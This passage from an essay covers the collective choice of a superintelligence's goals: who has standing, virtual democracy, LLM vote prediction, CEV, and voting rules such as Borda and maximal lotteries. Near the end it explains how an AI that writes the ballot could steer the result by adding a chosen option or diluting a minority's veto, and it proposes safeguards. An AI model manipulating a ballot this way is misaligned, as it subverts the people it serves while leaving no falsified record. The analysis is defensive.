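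The AI's decisions also affect which future people will exist. Baum's example is posthumans, people whom technology has radically enhanced. If most living humans would rather stay as they are, an AI that counts only their views may prevent posthumans from ever existing. If the AI also counts posthumans' views, it must weigh the wishes of beings who will exist only if it decides in their favor.

Animals already exist, and a proxy for them would probably vote for slower cars, which hit fewer animals. Animals can't answer a questionnaire, but researchers can watch their behaviour or scan their brains. Baum points out that researchers would need sweeping assumptions to turn the results into a view about what an AI should do. He also considers robots that manage livestock. They might treat animals even worse than human farmhands do if they learned only from farm managers, but if they learned from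 the animals too, they might find gentler methods or decide to set the animals free.

### The argument for starting from living humans

Arbital's page recommends basing CEV on all living humans and relying on them to care about everyone else. If people ought to care about other mammals, most of them would reach that conclusion after enough thought, and the AI would act on it. If they wouldn't, giving mammals votes could make a mistake permanent. The mammals might also turn out to want something horrible, such as a world in which they ruled over other animals that suffered.

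The page acknowledges that similar reasons would justify listening only to the people who built the AI, so its argument rests mainly on politics. "Everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on because it is simple and obvious. Living people might also fight over the AI if it ignored them, whereas animals and the dead can't withdraw their support. The living can later choose to give the dead a share.

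A reader's comment on the same page argues that this reasoning undermines the page's conclusion. If the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to make fighting unattractive, which means more for the investors, researchers and regulators who could do most to obstruct the project. The page also proposes including very young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't obstruct anything, on the grounds that ignoring them would be unkind and that they will be present in the future the AI creates. But ignoring animals would also be unkind, and both animals and future people will be present in that future.

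In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret compares a CEV of humans only with a CEV of men only. After enough reflection, men might decide to care about women as much as about themselves, but few people would risk women's future on that. Moret thinks animals would be at greater risk than women, because people care most about those who resemble them and already inflict great suffering on farm animals for taste. A superintelligence that shared this indifference might spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets.

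Moret's evidence from factory farming is not decisive, because it shows how people behave now, while CEV depends on what they would want after much more thought. It still makes relying on human sympathy look dangerous. A constitution could give animals consideration without giving them votes by forbidding the AI to make them suffer severely. Humans would still have to write that rule, but it would keep protecting animals if voters later stopped caring, and nobody would have to guess animals' political preferences.

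### Digital minds

Unlike animals, an AI might ask for the vote. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses machine minds that are conscious, have desires, and can reason and make their own decisions. Nobody knows whether such minds exist yet. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) does not rule out that some of today's AIs are already slightly conscious.

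Digital minds may deserve standing, because the material a mind runs on seems a poor reason to ignore it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar reasons to justify oppressing other humans. One objection is that digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and ordinary democratic principles would then give them control over taxes and property. Baum suggests that denying AIs the vote only because they would win might be unjust, as it was unjust for South Africa's white minority to disenfranchise the black majority under apartheid. He also mentions the proposal that nobody build AIs that deserve standing, which avoids the dilemma but could mean giving up the most capable AIs.

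If 10,000 driverless cars each had a conscious driver that preferred to go slowly, these drivers could outvote every human in both countries. If they all ran identical software, it would be unclear whether they counted as 10,000 voters or one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse the threat of one mind whose interests outweigh a human's with the threat of many minds that together outweigh humanity. Only the second threat applies in an election where each mind has one vote.

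Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. Digital minds might create so much wealth that even this small share would make humans far richer than they are now. The deal would be hard to maintain when digital minds have nearly all the votes, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep it. This might work, but anyone else who could create minds could use the same method to win an election.

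### Voters who copy themselves

In the rich country, speed won by 600 to 400. Suppose its people can now upload their minds to computers, and one of the 400 makes 201 copies of herself, each with a vote. The copies all agree with her, so slow driving wins by 601 to 600. Someone on the other side can make two copies and win by 602 to 601, and before long the election goes to whoever can afford the most computers. In the story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr. Evil is losing the race to build a superintelligence. Shortly before his rivals start CEV, he makes a trillion slightly different copies of himself, which leaves the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight.

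Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. One possible change is to make a creator share her vote with her copies. The woman and her 201 copies would then have a single vote, and speed would win by 600 to 400 again. This seems fair on the day she makes them, when they are practically the same person. Thirty years later the copies may have different friends, jobs and politics, but each will still have about half a percent of a vote. The rule also doesn't cover minds that somebody designs from scratch, unless they share their designer's vote.

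Participants in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among uploaded minds, suggested that copies should have to wait to vote, as children do, until they have grown apart from the original. But people could design copies that never grow apart. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans. To a mind running a thousand times faster, a wait of 18 calendar years would feel like 18,000 years, while 18 years of its own time would pass in less than a week. Another suggestion was to require a minimum difference between a copy and the original. People could meet that requirement by changing a copy's taste in music but not its politics. If officials insisted on different politics, they would be choosing how the copies voted.

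A government could instead limit the copying of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, society would probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits or making parents prove they could support each child. Enforcing a limit on copying would mean monitoring private computers, which Shulman and Bostrom think society will need to do anyway. The government would also have to decide whether illegal copies could vote. Letting them vote would reward whoever broke the law, but otherwise there would be an underclass of people who had done nothing wrong.

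For a one-off vote, the best remedy may be to close the electoral roll at a date before anyone could copy themselves. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* asks why this would be fair, since a roll from 2000 favours groups that grew quickly between 1900 and 2000, and a roll from 1900 favours groups that grew before then. Any date is somewhat arbitrary, but an early one prevents people from winning by copying themselves, though it doesn't stop a faction from killing its opponents. A closed roll works much worse if people vote every year, because the electorate shrinks as its members die. Replacing them would mean adding newcomers, and somebody would have to decide which newcomers counted.

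## Finding out what people want

Once designers have decided who has standing, they have to find out what those people want. They could count ballots, let people study and discuss the question before they answer, build models that predict how each person would vote, or have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more. Each successive method can produce results further from what anyone has said.

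An example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) shows why they might want to go that far. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. A ballot would record a vote for box A, and a perfect prediction of his vote would also be box A. He gets the diamond only if the method corrects his mistake and gives him box B, which he didn't ask for.

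### Ballots and informed discussion

Ballots are the easiest method to check, because voters know what they voted for. But voters have little reason to find out which option would serve them best. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes the problem of "rational ignorance": learning about complicated issues takes time, and a single vote almost never changes an election, so nobody has a selfish reason to do the work. If every adult in the world voted on a superintelligence's goals, the chance of casting the deciding vote would be almost zero, and many people might spend less time on the decision than on choosing a phone.

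The way a vote works also affects the answers. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one holds them accountable for their choices. The two can produce different results, and neither result is obviously the true one. Whoever writes the question also decides which options people can choose.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to deal with voters' ignorance. Organisers poll a representative sample of the public, give them information, let them discuss the issue in small groups, and then poll them again. The second poll estimates what everyone would think after a similar chance to consider the question. Suppose 30% of the public supports a ban on some use of AI, but support within the sample rises to 55% after a weekend of discussion. An AI that followed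 the second poll would be acting on a view that most people don't hold, though they might hold it after a similar weekend.

This is already a mild form of extrapolation, but real people have done the thinking, and anyone can ask them why they changed their minds. The main doubts are about who takes part and what influences them. Typically, only about 8–13% of people invited to citizens' assemblies, a similar kind of forum, accept. Revel and Pénigaud add that members may come to agree out of conformity, and that organisers usually choose the experts and frame the question.

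### Virtual democracy

Assemblies are too slow for an AI's everyday decisions, so virtual democracy uses predictions of people's votes instead. Procaccia (2026), in the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, divides it into three steps. First, people compare pairs of options. Next, an algorithm fits a model of each person's preferences to their answers. Then, whenever a decision comes up, the algorithm uses these models to predict how each person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

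In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Employees called dispatchers decided where each donation went. On a busy day each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place, and they often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

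The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, local poverty, the number of weeks since their last donation, and several other factors.

Each model scores an organisation by multiplying every factor by a weight and adding up the results. Person i's score for organisation x is βᵢ · x, where x lists the factors and βᵢ lists that person's weights. People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds random noise to both organisations' scores and predicts that the person will pick the one with the higher result. With the amount of noise in Procaccia's version, an organisation that scores 0.5 more than the other before noise is added should be picked about 69% of the time. The algorithm looks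 for the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

Participants could also write their own scoring rules, such as assigning a certain number of points for high poverty. The 15 who stayed to the end compared the model based on their rules with the one fitted to their answers, without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rules. For the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models matched an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new questions, and the written rules matched 78%. One fitted model matched only 56%, barely better than chance.

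People sometimes expressed different views under the two methods, like Baum's environmentalist, who drives fast but believes in driving slowly. One employee gave more weight to travel time when she compared organisations, because the questions reminded her of her daily work, but her written rules favoured poor areas. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, even though they matched 76% of his answers and the fitted model matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles.

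The Borda count then combined the models' rankings. Procaccia recommends it because prediction errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose totals are far enough apart. All but one participant thought that people's voting power should depend on their roles. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, so each employee counted about eight times as much as each donor.

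Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
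| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The more even distribution doesn't prove much about virtual democracy, since choosing recipients at random spread the food even more evenly. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because the participants had asked for it and random choice doesn't produce it. But this was a simulation, so it can't show whether volunteers would have made the trips. The researchers also didn't build models of the people who ate the food, and relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them.

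### How well language models predict votes

A list of eight factors may be enough for deciding where to send bread, but it is hardly enough for deciding what a superintelligence should do. A language model can read a proposal on any subject and guess how a particular person would vote on it. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) distinguishes between predicting individual votes and predicting a group's total, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Suppose that 60 of 100 people support a proposal, and a model gets 20 supporters and 20 opponents wrong. It predicts the total exactly but misrepresents 40 people. Now suppose that 52 people support the proposal, and the model gets ten of them wrong and everyone else right. It predicts 90% of the votes correctly but predicts that the majority is opposed.

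Models can predict vote totals well. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) gave models the social and demographic profiles of Czech voters and asked how these people had voted in the 2021 parliamentary election. The totals from versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were about as accurate as late pre-election estimates by major polling agencies. That is impressive, but a past election is a fairly easy test because the result may have been in the model's training data.

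The evidence on individuals is mixed. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested whether models could predict which proposals people preferred. The proposals came from the programmes of the Brazilian presidential candidates Lula and Bolsonaro. After further training on people's choices, the models beat a rule based only on each person's political orientation in 21 of 24 cases. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do.

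*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is less encouraging. A digital twin is a language model given information about a particular person so that it can answer as they would. The twins had some success at identifying who would be more receptive to a policy. But at predicting whether someone would agree with it, they were barely better than a model given no information about the person. Their answers also tended to be more rational, more knowledgeable and more favourable to technology than those of the people they stood in for. The bias towards technology would be a particular problem in a vote on how much power to give an AI.

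Errors may also affect the people who most need protection. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research in which models predicted the answers of majority groups better than those of minorities and sometimes caricatured the groups they represented. Giving the models more information about each person helped. The wording of a question can matter too. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict answers to exit polls, and compared its predictions for all voters with those for each candidate's supporters. GPT-4o's typical voter resembled a Kamala Harris supporter on questions about political issues, but a Donald Trump supporter on questions about how well the government was working.

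Many of these tests used models now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. However, researchers can only measure accuracy on questions people have already answered. Nobody has voted on what a superintelligence should do with other planets, so nobody could tell whether a model's predictions on that question were accurate.

A model can also be used to advise voters rather than predict their votes. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Google's Gemini recommended parties to people based on their policy views. For a slim majority, it recommended a party closer to their views than the one they supported. In just over 10% of cases, following the advice risked a worse match. The recommendations would be poor predictions of how people would vote, but they seem useful as advice for most of them, because they point to a party that fits their views better.

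### Coherent extrapolated volition

CEV takes the same idea much further. In the 2004 text, the people whose wishes count have not only learned and thought more, but have also become more like the people they want to be and "grown up farther together". The AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and predict how their wishes would develop. Arbital describes three directions in which it would extrapolate each person:

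- **More knowledge.** A friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the fridge. You bring lemonade, because you think your friend would ask for it if she could see inside the fridge.
- **More arguments.** Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society.
- **More self-knowledge and self-control.** Someone who wants to ban green shoes for everyone's good might change his mind if he could see that he was mostly bitter towards the people who wear them.

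The phrase about growing up together means that the AI would also predict how people influence one another, since nobody develops values alone.

Yudkowsky expects three kinds of difficulty. "Spread" means that the AI can't predict what someone would want, perhaps because it depends on chance. "Muddle" means that someone's wishes contradict each other, as when a man would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he looked inside, so the distance is short. At medium distance, someone would need years of education and argument to agree, and at long distance they couldn't understand the wish at all.

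The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would stop a rogue AI from turning people into paperclips, because practically everybody would want that prevented, but it would leave pizza toppings alone, because people would probably still disagree about them. Agreement need not be unanimous, and strength of feeling counts. A strong and consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Arbital suggests that a few people who cared intensely about animals could protect them if everyone else gained little from hurting them.

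In Yudkowsky's first version of the rules, it takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when the AI is predicting what we will want far in the future. He imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. In that case, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

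He had doubts about these rules before he finished the text. If changing the original design took nearly universal agreement, its mistakes might be impossible to remove, so he made the rules optional. He intends CEV mainly as a starting point. The AI would find out what people want it to run, and they might want something entirely different. He also expects direct votes to take over gradually as people become wise enough that their decisions match their extrapolated wishes.

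If people's wishes don't agree on a question, the AI should do nothing about it. Arbital concludes that if they agree on almost nothing, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly and should rethink it. Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three attempts, because with many attempts they could keep changing the definition until they got an answer they liked. Arbital adds that if a definition passed after a dozen failures, its flaws would probably just be better hidden. The AI should never force an answer, and should instead stop safely and visibly.

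Yudkowsky thinks agreement is more likely than it looks, because many disputes rest on mistakes of fact, and because hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. However, hatreds cancel out only when they are mutual. If most of the world's peoples despised the same small minority, their hatreds would add up too, and CEV would have to rely on further thought to remove them.

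Yudkowsky doesn't recommend CEV for a first superintelligence. One reason, according to Arbital, is that CEV requires an AI that acts independently on an open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than an AI with a limited task. Another is that even phrases like "know more" are complicated and depend on values, so engineers would need to teach the AI what these phrases mean before it could begin. Arbital recommends building a limited AI first. Rival groups could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards. In a 2023 note on the page, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for unenhanced humans to attempt, even with a long time to think about it.

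### Combining the views people hold now

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects to the extrapolation itself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred plans to murder Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. A better Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) changes the murder to a marriage. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is clever and sexy, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. A better Fred might be disgusted by this. By the same reasoning, Fred doesn't really want to marry Susie, and an AI that told him so and acted on it would alarm most people.

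Goertzel also doubts that there is a single better version of Fred to consult. Fred could develop in many directions, depending on chance and the people he meets, and different ways of averaging these future Freds could give different answers about Susie.

His alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), starts from the goals and beliefs that people have today. The AI searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to people's own sets, and how well evidence supports its beliefs. In a town where nearly everyone wants a clean river and wrongly thinks the local factory is harmless, CAV would keep the goal. It would change the belief if the evidence against the factory was strong enough, even though the result would then be less like what people think now. It would not predict what sort of people the townsfolk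 might become after learning the truth.

How strong the evidence has to be depends on how the designers weight the four criteria, and Goertzel doesn't specify the weights. He regards this flexibility as an advantage and suspects that CEV would require similar choices if anyone defined it as precisely. He is probably right about CEV, but then under either scheme the designers' choices could determine whether the factory stays open.

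Goertzel admits that CAV would keep more of humanity's faults. In 1750 it would probably have approved of slavery, as a vote would have, because the belief that slavery is acceptable isn't a factual error that evidence can correct. He replies that CAV would change as people changed, and that growing out of one's mistakes is part of being human. This is a good reply if people remain free to change and the AI keeps taking their new views into account, but people would have remained enslaved in the meantime.

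### Correcting mistakes that nobody can check

Extrapolation is useful only when its result differs from what people think they want, which is also when they have the most trouble checking it. Fred can look in box B if an AI tells him the diamond is there. But if it tells him that after fifty years of thought he would want to give up private property, this would feel the same to him whether the AI had understood him better than he understands himself or had malfunctioned.

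Yudkowsky accepts this point when one human is helping another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in one another's lives. Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, because a superintelligence that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it. The judge couldn't steer the result towards his own wishes, but he might reject a good future because it shocked him. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks inspecting the output of their own coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and being horrified that it contained no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refused on principle to look, they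 might miss a fault in the program that would turn their world into paperclips.

Even a narrow-minded judge would probably be worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of extrapolations are sound and 20% are disastrously wrong. The judge rejects 95% of the disasters, but he is so easily shocked that he also rejects half of the sound ones. Only about 2.4% of the extrapolations he approves are then disasters, compared with 20% without him. Humanity often has to go without a good result, but it can try again, as long as nobody builds something worse in the meantime. The calculation assumes that the judge can recognise a disaster. If an extrapolation goes far enough, he might not understand the result, and his approval would then be little evidence that it was sound.

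### Whether a prediction can count as consent

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen each year and decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud ask why such a system shouldn't replace elections if it were accurate enough. They argue that voters can see that each ballot counts once but can't see how a language model works, and that people can't give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand. A model also can't take responsibility for a bad decision. And if people believed a machine was wiser than they were, nobody would feel qualified to challenge it. They conclude that AI summaries and predictions of public opinion should inform political debate but never make binding decisions.

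Better engineering could address part of this. The food-rescue models were simple enough to draw as graphs, so participants could see how much weight the models gave to poverty or distance. But even a perfectly transparent and accurate prediction of what someone would choose is not a choice that person has made. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her, because she is entitled to refuse, even for a bad reason.

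The best reply is that people can consent to a proxy instead of to each decision. Voters already do this when they elect representatives, who then decide thousands of matters most voters never hear about. Lee and colleagues' participants trained their models, tested them, and in most cases chose which one would represent them. A human dispatcher would still make the final decision, and nearly all the participants welcomed this. If people can inspect, correct and withdraw their models, it seems reasonable to say they have authorised the votes their models cast.

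Even in this small study, eight of the 23 participants dropped out before the stage at which people chose between their models, and the final system still used the dropouts' models. A worldwide version would have to either give billions of people several hours each to check their proxies or count votes from models that their owners had never examined.

People could also consent to CEV in advance. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to settle it by experiment. But the scientists can inspect the experiment and repeat it. People who voted for CEV would be accepting conclusions they might never understand, on behalf of children who had no vote, and they might not be able to withdraw.

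Yudkowsky doesn't claim that CEV would have people's consent. He writes that it "has no moral authority" and compares it to emergency first aid. Doctors treat unconscious patients according to what they think the patients would want, and this may be a fair defence of an AI that stops an imminent catastrophe. It doesn't extend to decisions that can wait for people to answer. For those, the AI could tell people what it expected them to conclude, explain why, and let them vote. Yudkowsky suspects this would do harm, because people should invent their own philosophies and not get them from a machine. That is a real concern, but if the AI kept its reasoning from people, they would have no way to object to it.

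## Combining rankings into one decision

Once designers know what each person wants, they still have to combine those views into one decision. Most of the theory assumes each person ranks the options from best to worst. In the example at the start, the 23 voters produced a different winner under each of three rules, and Arrow's theorem explains why none of those rules is simply the correct one.

### What Arrow proved

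Arrow looked for a rule that takes everybody's ranking and returns a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for such a rule:

- It works for any combination of rankings that people might submit.
- It always returns a proper ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
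- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always shares, whatever everyone else prefers.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

The proof shows that under a rule that met the other four conditions, power would shrink into one person's hands. Call a group decisive if it always gets what its members unanimously prefer, whatever everyone else thinks. By the third condition, all the voters together are decisive. Now take any decisive group, split it into Reds and Blues, and suppose that people rank three options like this:

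| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | A | B | C |
| Blues | B | C | A |
| Everyone else | C | A | B |

Reds and Blues all prefer B to C, so the rule must put B above C. If it also puts B above A, the Blues have got their way against everyone else. If it doesn't, then A is at least level with B and so above C, and the Reds have got their way against everyone else.

Suppose the rule ranked B above A when only the Blues preferred B. Independence means it must do so whenever people divide in the same way on those two options, whatever they think of C. Now suppose the Blues rank B first, A second and C third, while everyone else puts A above both B and C. The rule puts B above A by independence, and A above C because everybody agrees. It must therefore put B above C, even if everyone except the Blues prefers C. Repeating this step with other options shows that the Blues are decisive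 about everything. They can then be split in the same way until the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator.

Majority voting works well with two options. With more than two, the theorem shows only that every rule breaks a condition for some possible set of rankings, which may not be the set people actually have. It also doesn't cover rules that use more information than rankings or that leave part of the decision to chance. The theorem is therefore narrower than the conclusion some people draw from it, following the political scientist William Riker, that "the will of the people" is an illusion.

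Conitzer and colleagues point out that designers who use rankings alone usually have to give up some independence. The choice between two options can then depend on which other options somebody put on the ballot.

### The majority's choice or the compromise

Suppose that 100 people are choosing between three draft constitutions for a superintelligence.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
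|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 55 to 45 and beats C by the same margin. This makes A the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. But B wins under the Borda count, with 145 points to A's 110 and C's 45.

The case for B is that everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. If A would ruin the lives of those 45 and B would only mildly disappoint the other 55, B is surely better. But rankings don't record how strongly people feel, so it could just as well be that the 55 can't bear B and the 45 hardly mind either way. The Borda count in effect uses the number of options people place between A and B as a measure of how strongly they feel, and that number depends on which options are on the ballot.

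If C is removed, A wins the Borda count by 55 to 45. Nobody prefers C to B, so there is no good reason to adopt C, yet including it makes B win. A textbook chapter, Stanford's *Aggregation*, notes that the Borda count satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which the result between two options may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. This weaker condition doesn't prevent the reversal here, because adding C changes that number.

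The idea behind the Borda count goes back to Ramon Lull in the 13th century, and Nicholas of Cusa recommended it in the 15th for electing Holy Roman Emperors. Unlike the pool of plausible emperors, a set of draft constitutions is easy to enlarge, because anyone can write another.

### Cycles and maximal lotteries

The majority's choice is not always available. Suppose the 100 people rank the drafts differently:

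| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

A now beats B by 65 to 35, a margin of 30. B beats C by 75 to 25, a margin of 50, and C beats A by 60 to 40, a margin of 20. Every draft loses to another. If the chairman holds a vote between two drafts and then puts the winner against the third, he can get any result he likes by choosing which pair goes first. Starting with A against B makes C win, starting with B against C makes A win, and starting with A against C makes B win.

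A maximal lottery resolves the cycle by chance. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name a draft, and the player whose draft loses the majority vote pays the other one pound for each vote in the margin. Someone who always names A will lose to an opponent who names C, so a good player mixes her choices, as in rock-paper-scissors. Her best mix is to name A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. If her opponent names A, she loses 30 pounds when she has named B and wins 20 when she has named C, so her average gain is −0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 0. Her average gains against B and C are also zero. The group picks a draft at random with these chances, and no other draft or lottery would get more votes than this one on average in a head-to-head vote.

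Such a lottery always exists and is nearly always unique. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery picks it for certain, so it picks A in the 55 to 45 example. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that this is the only rule of its kind to meet two further conditions, which no rule that avoids chance can meet together. If two electorates separately arrive at the same lottery, they must also arrive at it when combined, and adding variants of one option must not affect the chances of the others.

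It also has some strange properties. In a three-way cycle, each draft's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose ten of the 40 people in the top row move C from last place to first, so that they now rank C, A, B. C's chance stays at 30% despite the added support, while A's falls to 30% and B's doubles to 40%, even though these ten people now like B least.

Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies which found that cycles occur in real elections but are probably not widespread. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% of the time with 50.

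The subject of the vote matters too. If three equal groups are dividing up wealth and each cares only about its own share, majority voting always produces a cycle, because whatever the division, two groups can outvote the third and split its share. A vote on who gets what from a superintelligence could easily have this problem.

### Near-duplicate options

In the 55 to 45 example, C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which would explain why everyone ranks it just below B. Options that every voter ranks next to each other are called clones, and adding a clone of B changed the winner of the Borda count.

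Under plurality voting, where people name only their favourite, clones hurt an option instead of helping it. If somebody adds a copy of A and the 55 people split 28 to 27 between the two versions, B wins with 45 votes. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat won with 116,677 votes, although the Republican and a rival who had lost the Republican primary got 182,442 between them. The economist Nicolaus Tideman, who formally defined clones in 1987, recalls winning a school election by nominating his opponent's best friend.

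Instant runoff, ranked pairs and maximal lotteries all resist clones, so adding a copy of one option can't help or harm the others. All three choose A in the 55 to 45 example, with or without C. But a rule can resist clones and still choose the wrong clone, as Berker and colleagues show with an example in which A1 and A2 are versions of the same draft.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
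|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

Instant runoff eliminates A2 first, because only two people rank it top, and A1 goes on to win even though nine of the 12 people prefer A2 to A1. This matters a great deal if A2 contains a clause that lets people shut the AI down and A1 doesn't, but hardly at all if the versions differ only in punctuation. Maximal lotteries and one variant of ranked pairs avoid the problem, because they give the same result as choosing the best draft first and then its best version.

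These guarantees hold only for perfect clones. Two near-identical drafts stop being perfect clones if even one voter ranks something between them, and among millions of voters someone will. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) shows that with four or more options, none of the clone-resistant rules it examines resists imperfect clones in every case. However, in data from Scottish local elections, small mock juries and figure-skating judges, the closer two similar options were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one changed the result. Officials might look for near-duplicates and merge them before the vote, but *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (2025) finds that most versions of this task are too hard for a computer to solve efficiently in general.

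### When the AI writes the ballot

So far we have assumed that someone gives the voters a short list of options. But a constitution with just 300 yes-or-no clauses could take about 2 × 10^90 forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People can't rank that many, so someone has to choose the few they see, and the obvious candidate is an AI.

Researchers have begun to adapt voting theory to this problem. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) treats every possible statement as a candidate. A language model writes promising statements and predicts how people would judge them, so nobody has to draw up a full list. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) look for statements that no group of voters can veto. Roughly, a group with 10% of the voters can veto a statement if all its members prefer more than 90% of the possible statements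 to it. Checking every statement is impossible, so they use an algorithm that samples statements and voters, which worked well in tests on artificial data.

This gives minorities some protection, but "90% of the possible drafts" depends on how the AI comes up with drafts. If half of its drafts would badly harm a group with 10% of the voters, the group can block only the worst tenth of all drafts, which is a fifth of the harmful ones. The AI could weaken the group's veto by writing more drafts that harm it.

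An AI could also change the result by adding one well-chosen option. In the cycle above, if only A and B are on the ballot, A wins by 65 to 35 and the maximal lottery picks it for certain. Adding C gives B a 20% chance. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a simpler example with three voters, in which a new option raises the loser's chance from zero to one in three. So an AI that wanted B could write a C that beats A but that most of B's opponents rank below B. It would not need to falsify any ballots, and voters might welcome the extra choice.

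Random ballot draws one person's ballot and adopts its first choice. It doesn't have this fault, because a new option can only take first places away from the old ones. But it has a worse fault, which is that if one person in a thousand would most like to see humanity end, there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity ends. A maximal lottery, by contrast, gives no chance to an option that loses every head-to-head vote.

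It seems safer to keep a clone-resistant rule and limit the AI's control over the ballot. Several independently built AIs could write drafts, any large enough group of citizens could add its own, and the organisers could publish the method for choosing a shortlist before anyone sees the drafts. These measures don't help if the AIs all favour the same result.

### One draw for the whole future

Lotteries are easiest to accept when they are repeated often, because everyone gets a turn before long, even though nobody gets their way every time. Brandl and colleagues imagine coworkers using maximal lotteries to decide where to have lunch. If their tastes form the cycle above, then in 1,000 lunches they will eat at A about 500 times, at B about 200 and at C about 300.

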